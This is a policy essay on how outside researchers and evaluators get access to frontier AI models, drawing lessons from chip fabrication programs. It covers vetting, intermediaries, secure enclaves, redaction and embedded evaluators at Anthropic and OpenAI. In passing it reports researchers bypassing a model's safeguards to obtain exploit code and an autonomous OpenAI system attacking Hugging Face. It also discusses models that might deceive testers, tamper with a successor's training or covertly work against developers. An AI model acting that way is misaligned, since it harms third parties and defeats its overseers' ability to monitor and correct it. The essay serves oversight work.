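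Export limits have reached AI models too, with a much broader effect than in chip research. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued its directive against the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Such a rule in chip research keeps certain students off certain projects, but Anthropic took its models offline altogether, probably in part because a company selling to the public does not normally know its customers' nationalities. Anthropic said the reason for the directive was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Bove (2026) reported that access had resumed worldwide.

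### The missing tier for alignment research

In mid-2026, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of application programs for cybersecurity but of none that lifted the safeguards on AI research. Anthropic's later programs do not lift them either. Under the October rules, verification changes only the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's other route to Mythos is a program for life sciences.

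Private agreements may fill it for a few groups. METR's special version of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest public example, but METR had it for an evaluation, and its staff may not have been able to use it to speed up their own research. Another comment said that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the classifiers that restrict AI research.

Some alignment groups could get part of what they need from the cyber program. AI control researchers, who had complained about cyber safeguards, can apply as individuals for Defense Access. But an experiment in which a model tries to sabotage its overseers may require the model to write exploits, which falls under Red Team Access. The published routes to that tier are for testing firms, government teams and in-house red teams. An in-house team needs proof of its organization's security program, such as a recognized security certificate or a paid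 bug bounty that has run for a year. An alignment nonprofit with ten employees may have neither, even if it handles the model carefully.

A program for alignment research would need its own criteria. It could ask whether the applicant can keep account credentials safe, what the experiment requires the model to do, and whether the work would mainly help someone build a more capable model. The last is the hardest to judge, as the dispute over Fable 5's silent safeguards showed.

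### Vetting institutions or projects

Anthropic argues for vetting because cybersecurity is "inherently dual use", meaning that the same skill can be used to find flaws and fix them or to find flaws and exploit them. Chip design seldom raises this problem. A bad design wastes the designer's money and some space on a wafer, and the foundry mainly worries about its own secrets. A model without safeguards could help someone attack a hospital or a power company that never agreed to take the risk. Checking an applicant's identity and purpose is therefore easier to justify in AI than for a student ordering a tile from Tiny Tapeout.

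The simplest approach is to vet the institution. One review can cover many people and years of work, and an organization with a security team is less likely to have its credentials stolen. But reviewers who approve a university learn little about what any one of its thousands of students will do. This approach also excludes capable people outside approved institutions.

Reviewers who vet each project can match access to what the research needs. A researcher who studies how a model represents the rules of grammar may need activations, but does not need a model without cyber safeguards. An evaluator who measures hacking ability does need such a model, but may be able to work from its outputs alone. The access levels AL1 to AL3 do not separate these needs, because they rank access by depth and already include unguarded versions at AL1. A project review would have to consider depth and safeguards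 separately.

The drawback of reviewing projects is that the reviewers can steer the research. American chip academics had this problem when they had to work on a topic the sponsor chose to get free access to advanced processes. Exploratory work suffers most, because researchers cannot describe an experiment that they will think of only after seeing the first results.

A provider could check an institution's security once and then ask for a short description of each project. The description would determine which safeguards to lift, who may use the model and for how long. Anthropic's cyber program already works partly this way. It verifies the organization, assigns a tier based on the type of work, and limits access in the two higher tiers to members of the team named in the application. The same structure would suit alignment research if project descriptions could be broad.

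Vetting is harder to defend when the applicant's research might compete with the provider's. After Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected in Fortune (2026) that a company that wants to slow down self-improving AI should stop using its top model for that work itself and let everyone else use it. Anthropic defended the restriction, Fortune reported, as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

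Howard's proposal would not stop progress, since rivals could use the model to catch up and then go further. But it does identify a conflict of interest, because a company that decides who may do AI research with its model also decides how much help its competitors get. The conflict is weaker in cybersecurity, where a company gains little by turning away an honest defender.

### Criteria and appeals

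Companies that vet researchers themselves may also favor those they already know or like. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. They concluded that developers, as gatekeepers, can favor research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. They also warned that the selection processes might lack the staff and transparency needed to earn trust.

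Companies have the opportunity to play favorites, but proving that they do would require records of the applications they accepted and refused. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that connections have mattered. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that in the GPT-4 era an outsider could get OpenAI's base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant, by sending a Slack message. That favored people who knew whom to message. Basu and colleagues describe something similar in chip research, where access came through "personal networks and serendipitous or historical connections."

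Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal their special access. Some said disclosure could attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the companies, which might then become less willing to grant any access. A critic replied that refusing a request takes a company almost no effort, and that evaluators should be free to complain when they lack the access they need. The risk from hackers is a good reason to keep account details secret, but a company could publish how many groups have each type of access without naming them.

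Harrington and Vermeulen recommended subsidized access, a structured program that gives researchers enough access to models and data, and a transparent appeals process with a fast track for researchers. Appeals matter because a developer may suspend an account for violating its terms when the user was testing the model's safety.

Honest applicants need appeals too, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access and ten are malicious. If reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, or about 500 people, then about 98% of those rejected are honest. Even with a fairly accurate screen, most rejected applicants will be honest because honest applicants so greatly outnumber malicious ones.

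Anthropic's cyber program follows some of the Mozilla study's recommendations. Anthropic publishes the program's criteria, tells applicants which evidence will help, and gives target times for most decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic, which can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a policy violation.

Repeated applications also help malicious applicants. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each time, and reviewers ignore earlier attempts, the chance of getting through at least once in seven applications is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. An appeal in which a second reviewer sees the full record would be safer. It would also be more useful to an honest applicant who has no new evidence but thinks the first reviewer made a mistake.

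Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious proposal was that policymakers create an access program with an independent mediator. The EU already has a comparable arrangement under its Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms to study systemic risks. A national regulator decides who qualifies, considering both the institution and the project. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and show that they need the data and can protect it. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the EU's definition of a research organization may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy.

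## The intermediary between user and provider

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed an independent mediator for AI, whose position would be much like that of ISI, the institute that ran the chip fabrication program MOSIS. ISI did several jobs at once, and an AI intermediary might need to do only some of them.

### The jobs ISI combined

One of the intermediary's jobs was to keep users' designs secret. A researcher who gave a design directly to a chipmaker might later have to compete with a company that had a copy. Through ISI, the fabs, which were more likely competitors than the mask makers, received only the masks. The historians Roland and Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project, wrote that masks and finished chips were prohibitively difficult to decode. They also wrote that "only ISI had the electronic version" of users' designs, which is slightly too strong because mask makers received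 pattern files on tape.

ISI kept manufacturers' secrets too. Manufacturers talked openly with its staff once they believed that ISI respected their proprietary information. No manufacturer could have had such conversations with every student in a design course. ISI also gave each side a single contact, so a manufacturer had one customer with one set of requirements, and a designer had one procedure to learn.

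Quality control depended on seeing many users' results. A designer with 25 faulty chips could not tell a bad supplier from bad luck, and a supplier had an interest in blaming the design. ISI recorded defect rates for each type of job at each fabricator and used them to decide which fabricators to hire again. Cohen and Lewicki said they liked to probe every chip on a wafer so that nobody could claim that only the northern part was good.

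These records were useful because ISI could switch fabricators. Switching took engineering work, since the new fabricator had to support MOSIS's design rules and receive files its suppliers could use. ISI's staff also had to check whether their own new software produced the same mask as the old. They printed each pattern over the negative of the other on a single plate, which exposed every difference.

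Intermediaries in shared chip fabrication programs needed engineers to control quality, convert files and change suppliers, while keeping secrets and answering messages mostly required discretion and reliable procedures. An AI intermediary without technical staff could therefore hold contracts and pass on requests, but it could not tell whether a company had supplied the promised access.

### Secrets on both sides

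AI evaluation has a confidentiality problem that resembles the one ISI solved. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define it with sets. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

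P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

The evaluator and the company each need something the other wants to hide. The company's secrets include the weights, the training data and the details of its safeguards, while the evaluator's include its test questions and scoring methods. The company may not need the questions themselves, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. Watching every prompt is the obvious way to check, but it reveals the questions.

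A company that has seen the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score might then reflect memory instead of ability. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Even without the questions, knowing the test method can be enough to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

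Some companies promise certain customers that they won't retain their data, but outsiders have no clear way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

Letting the company see more of an evaluator's approach could improve the evaluation. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give evaluators more information about the model instead, although evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what its staff already know. This reply is convincing for a fixed test with a score but weaker for exploratory work, where evaluators may not know what to ask for. An evaluator could compromise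 by discussing a few sample questions with the company and keeping the rest secret.

One proposed solution is a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. Companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary, though special hardware can reduce the trust required.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues use one to run a company's model on an evaluator's questions without showing either to the other party:

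1. The processor's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognize a genuine signature.
2. One party rents a machine with such a chip and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company's staff would see only scrambled data.
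3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. Each party compares them with the hashes of the software it agreed to.
4. Both parties upload their code and secret material through encrypted connections. Each reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. A party can hide part of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
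5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The cloud company and the chip's manufacturer could still defeat the protection by working together. The parties have to trust them not to collude, which is easier than trusting a promise from the company under evaluation.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first use of double-blind evaluation on a proprietary model in August. The nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. Another nonprofit, OpenMined, supplied PySyft, the software that handled the uploads and approvals.

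The pilot required more trust in Google than the ideal design would. Rebuilding Gemini's software from public components was too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce each build of its operating system. Google thus owned the model, rented out the machine and vouched for the software. The arrangement makes accidental logging of the questions much less likely, but an evaluator who feared deliberate cheating would want a different cloud company and fully inspected code.

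The test was also limited in scale. It used one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and a small model that is now several generations old. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors. They would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design.

Preparation and approval took most of the time in an earlier trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute and described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of public biology questions in place of secret material. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the model and returning the results. Real secrets would also involve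 lawyers and security teams. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that routine outside scrutiny needs streamlined bureaucratic procedures as well as scalable technology.

An enclave can take over ISI's job of keeping information secret, but it cannot vet applicants, spot badly designed tests or persuade companies to take part.

### Anthropic as its own intermediary

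Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes another approach, meant to protect users' conversations. In a 2026 pilot, three outside teams studied how people use Anthropic's models without seeing any conversations. The teams came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

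They used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a researcher's question about it, such as what kind of guidance the user seeks. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and the researcher receives the descriptions and conversation counts for the rest.

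Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the process, which began in February with groups the company already knew and trusted. Anthropic's staff helped each team put its questions into a form the tool could use. The teams then practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the original conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions, the company ran the studies at its own expense, and employees read every cluster before releasing it. The teams had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first write-up.

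The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say over the findings, and the teams could publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of the tool. It also altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, and told the researchers why. It says it withheld descriptions of how people evaded its safeguards but released most other evidence of misuse.

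The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic's economists were working on a similar question, so METR's study will offer a partial check on their work.

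Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters. They identified none, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Readers can sometimes infer small groups that have been removed from a report. For example, if a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation was high. Anthropic does not count this as a breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

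The larger weakness is that researchers cannot check Claude's answers. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and does not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for outsiders. Practicing on WildChat helped only partly, because its conversations are more casual than Claude's usual traffic.

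Anthropic was both provider and intermediary in this pilot. It protected users from the researchers, but it also saw every research question, ran the only measuring instrument and decided which results to release. That arrangement is acceptable for a study of how people work with AI, but it would not suit an evaluator who needs to hide a test from the company. Anthropic found the pilot slow and costly, and has not decided how far it can expand it.

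### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, has tried to work out which protections each kind of access requires. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

The framework adopts the levels AL1 to AL3 and adds a matrix that rates each type of access against each security risk. A risk is high if the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, medium if it makes the attack considerably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

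| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that continues after it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. They stress that the ratings are indicative. Some of the gaps are odd, since an account that can read the weights would surely be dangerous if nobody closed it on time.

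The framework lists technical, procedural and contractual protections against each risk. The suggested protections against theft, for example, include secure enclaves, session logs and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Those against forgotten accounts include passwords that expire automatically and a checklist for ending each project. The framework's wider program consists of a common vocabulary for access, shared security practices and regular revision as companies and evaluators report incidents.

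In the table of protections, the developer is responsible for the technical measures and shares responsibility for most of the others with the evaluator. An intermediary has no tasks. Yet many of the shared duties, such as vetting staff, reviewing logs and closing accounts, are the same for every project, so one body could do them for many evaluators.

### Who could do the job

An AI intermediary would need good security, technical skill and the trust of both users and providers. It would also need to be free to work with several AI companies and to change its computing suppliers.

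| Candidate | Trust | Security | Technical skill | Freedom to change providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Sells no models, but priorities can change with the government | Can handle classified tests | High in a few countries | Can approach any company, but foreign ones may refuse |
| University center | Familiar to researchers | Difficult on an open campus | High, but students leave | High with public funding |
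| Nonprofit | Depends on its funders | Can rent secure hardware | Specialized but often small | High unless one company provides most of its income |
| Company | Low if it sells or invests in AI models | Usually the strongest | High | Low if it favors its own products |

Governments already have some of the necessary staff. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. But an institute's priorities can change quickly, as they did when the American center's work shifted toward national security in 2025. A government institute is the natural choice for tests that contain classified information, but its staff may have little time for a doctoral student's project.

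OpenMined has worked with several companies and governments, and NIST plans to use its software in research that will inform voluntary standards. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges several years of support from Coefficient Giving and early funding from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Funding from several rivals is less worrying than funding from one, but an intermediary that rules on disputes would need income that no AI company could withdraw.

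A commercial intermediary might struggle to find customers who can pay. Many people who knew MOSIS thought it a poor investment for venture capital, since almost all its users had public funding. The big cloud companies have the money and security staff for the role, but Google makes its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

ISI belonged to a university but earned its own income, mostly from DARPA, and had permanent technical staff, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A similar institute with a long public contract and rented secure hardware looks like the best choice for ordinary alignment research. It could leave classified tests to government.

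### Delay, theft and the lack of substitutes

An intermediary can slow access by adding another approval, depending on how many parties it connects. If 20 research groups each want access to five companies, they need 100 agreements. With an intermediary, each group and each company signs one, or 25 in total. For one group and one company, the intermediary raises the number of agreements from one to two. The saving also disappears if every company repeats the intermediary's checks.

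An intermediary also gives attackers a single target. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. An AI intermediary with accounts at five companies would be a similar target.

Without an intermediary, thieves have many smaller targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20 evaluators has a 2% chance per year of having its credentials stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If one intermediary holds all the credentials and has the same 2% risk, a theft is much rarer but exposes all 20 evaluators. The average number exposed per year is 0.4 in both cases. Centralizing therefore reduces the expected loss only if the intermediary is harder to rob than a typical evaluator, and much harder if its size attracts better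 thieves. Enclaves reduce what can be stolen, because the intermediary need not hold the weights or the test questions.

The lack of substitutes is harder to overcome. If a fabricator did poor work, MOSIS could send the same designs to another, because the user wanted a working chip and cared little who made it. An evaluator who wants to know whether Fable 5.2 deceives its users cannot find out by testing GPT-6. An AI intermediary can change its cloud company or its enclave software, but it cannot replace the model. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI company that dislikes the terms can walk away without penalty.

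Some research doesn't depend on a particular company's model. A group that uses a model to write code can choose whichever company offers the best terms. A group developing a lie detector can start with any capable model, though it eventually needs to test several. For these projects, an intermediary could direct users and funding toward the more cooperative companies.

To gain access to a particular model for evaluation, an AI intermediary would have to rely on comparisons between companies. If it proposed the same tests under the same access terms to every company, it could publish which ones had agreed and which had refused. Embarrassment is weaker pressure than a lost order, and a company with a strong commercial position might ignore it. MOSIS could withhold future orders from a supplier, but an AI intermediary would need the backing of a regulator or a large customer to have similar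 influence.

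## Ownership, secrecy and the right to publish

An intermediary that publicly compares AI companies needs permission to publish what it learns. University chip designers rarely struggle to get it, because their contracts separate the designer's work from the foundry's secrets. That separation is much harder when an outsider evaluates an AI company's own model.

### Who owns what on a shared wafer

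On a multi-project wafer, each customer normally owns its design and the foundry owns the process. The foundry or a library company still owns the design kit and any ready-made cells, and licenses them to the customer for chips made at that foundry. The foundry usually keeps the masks, and customers do not get whole wafers because these would reveal other customers' designs.

The chip companies that sold spare capacity in the early 1980s wanted rights in the designs. But a foundry with no products of its own has little use for a customer's circuit, and claiming rights in it would scare off other customers. Research consortia, by contrast, commonly want licenses to patents from the university work they fund.

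Publication rules follow the same division. The designer may normally publish the circuit diagram, a photograph of the die, and the chip's measured speed, power use and area, but not the foundry's device models, its design rules or the layouts inside its cells. Some foundries ask to read a draft first. If a student reports that an adder runs at 2 gigahertz and uses 3 milliwatts, readers learn how well the adder performs but almost nothing about the temperatures and chemicals used to make it. A good result also benefits the foundry by advertising its process.

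SkyWater's open kit goes further by giving everyone, under the widely used Apache License 2.0, a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy and adapt the files.

American law also protects the study of finished chips. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives a chip's layout ten years of protection but lets others reproduce it "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating the concepts or techniques" in it. Anyone who buys a chip can also take it apart without the maker's consent. In September 2023, for example, the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a new Huawei phone and found a processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process, which neither company had announced.

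The usual arrangement works less well for researchers who study the process itself, for example by measuring how a foundry's transistors age, because their results describe the foundry's product. This kind of chip research is the closest to AI evaluation. Authors often publish such measurements without absolute values, so a reader can see that a current fell by 10% but not how large it was.

### Licenses that forbade comparisons

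Makers of chip design software were stricter than foundries. They restricted the disclosure of benchmark results with a kind of license term that came from the database business. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle's licenses later forbade customers to "disclose results of any program benchmark tests without our prior consent," and people in the software trade still call such terms DeWitt clauses.

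Design software companies adopted similar terms. An academic who wanted to compare two commercial tools had to get permission or replace the tools' names with labels such as "Tool A" and "Tool B." The companies also restricted the sharing of scripts, the lists of commands that run a tool, because they owned the commands. So other groups could not repeat a published experiment exactly.

Some control is arguably reasonable, because these tools have hundreds of settings and a careless test can make a good product look bad. But a right to reply would address that problem without keeping the test secret.

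In 2022 two of the largest chip-design software companies, Cadence and Synopsys, began to let academics publish scripts for their tools. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego used this permission to examine Google's well-known claim about an AI system its researchers had trained to decide where the large blocks of a chip should go. In 2023 the group reported that a Cadence tool and a decades-old optimization method generally did better than Google's system. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped an important stage of training and used too little computing power. The dispute is bitter, but anyone can read the scripts and see which settings the two sides disagree about.

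This change did not create a general right to rank one company's tools against another's. Researchers who want that freedom can use open-source tools such as OpenROAD, which DARPA funded.

### When the finding is the secret

An AI evaluator is in the position of the academic who wants to compare commercial tools, with the added problem that much of the evidence is inside the company. For example, the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a company's own research includes how fast the research is going, which methods are working and how much computing they need, all of which rivals would like to know.

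This conflict shaped METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

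A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Anthropic let METR publish this important finding. But METR says much of the redacted evidence in its acceleration assessment had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't see it to check METR's reading.

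Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this matters more in AI safety than in an established field because the science of loss-of-control risk is immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Experts don't yet agree on how to read evidence about AI risk, so a published verdict is worth much less without that evidence.

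### What readers of a risk report could not see

A review that METR published on October 20 shows how withheld evidence can mislead readers even when reviewers are free to state their conclusions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

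Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. However, the public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

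This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company's monitor caught 14 of 20 serious incidents. The company withholds eight of the 20 because the details might help someone get past the monitor. Those eight include all six that the monitor missed, since they reveal the most about its weaknesses. The public report then describes 12 incidents, all of them caught, so readers see a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 70%.

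If the evaluator can say only that the hidden incidents were less favorable, readers know to lower their estimate but not by how much. Publishing the count of 14 out of 20 would give readers the right figure without revealing anything about individual incidents to attackers. A publication agreement could therefore guarantee the release of totals even where it lets the company withhold details. This would not work for every secret, because the company sometimes wants to hide the total itself, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

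An unused veto can also affect a review, because reviewers may soften passages they expect the company to reject. Nothing suggests this happened in October, but readers can't rule it out in any review the company can veto.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer outside scrutiny after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. The evaluators would check that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

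Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for such access. A test just before release comes too late if the model has already done serious damage during internal use, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about them.

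On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It said evaluators should have relevant expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

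The terms are generous compared with those of earlier evaluations. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

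For the November assessment, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, which covers much more than those categories. METR may have agreed to that assessment under older terms. Future reports will show whether the narrower rule applies in practice.

Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic on any terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

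The essay came out before Anthropic published its terms, and METR has since published findings that were awkward for the company. But the objection about revocable authority still holds. Although Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, a bank cannot remove those examiners.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 22, OpenAI published its expectations of outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. OpenAI expects assessors to examine whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards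 deception. It also expects them to test safeguards, using what it calls grey-box access.

Under these principles, companies get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and may request redactions. Security researchers have long accepted similar delays. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the company has fixed it. A delay without a fixed end would give an AI company much more control over when the public learns about problems.

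On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organizations that would take part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | Six people for four months |
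| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | A group of interpretability researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior during training, and the quality of OpenAI's monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Two planned assessments, the second agreed only in outline |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December |

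The four organizations have different relationships with OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

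OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two organizations disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first talks to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee.

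Apollo Research and Transluce will both write public reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material. For Apollo Research, these redactions can cover the evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI may not request one simply because a finding is unfavorable. The announcements describe these as requests, but Transluce expects that they could limit the evidence it can share, so they may be hard to refuse.

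Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumor and misunderstanding, but an employee's account of a problem that left no written record may not affect the report unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo Research is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm an account.

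The strictest term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceives its testers and the released models do not, Transluce's public report will cover only the released ones. Transluce therefore cannot publicly report the kind of harm that Apollo Research described in September, in which a model causes trouble inside the company before its release. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see them.

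In return, the assessors have the right to speak about their restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A chip designer has little use for these rights because the terms of a foundry contract do not change the measured speed of an adder, whereas the result of an AI evaluation may depend heavily on what the company let the evaluator see.

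### Objections and OpenAI's reply

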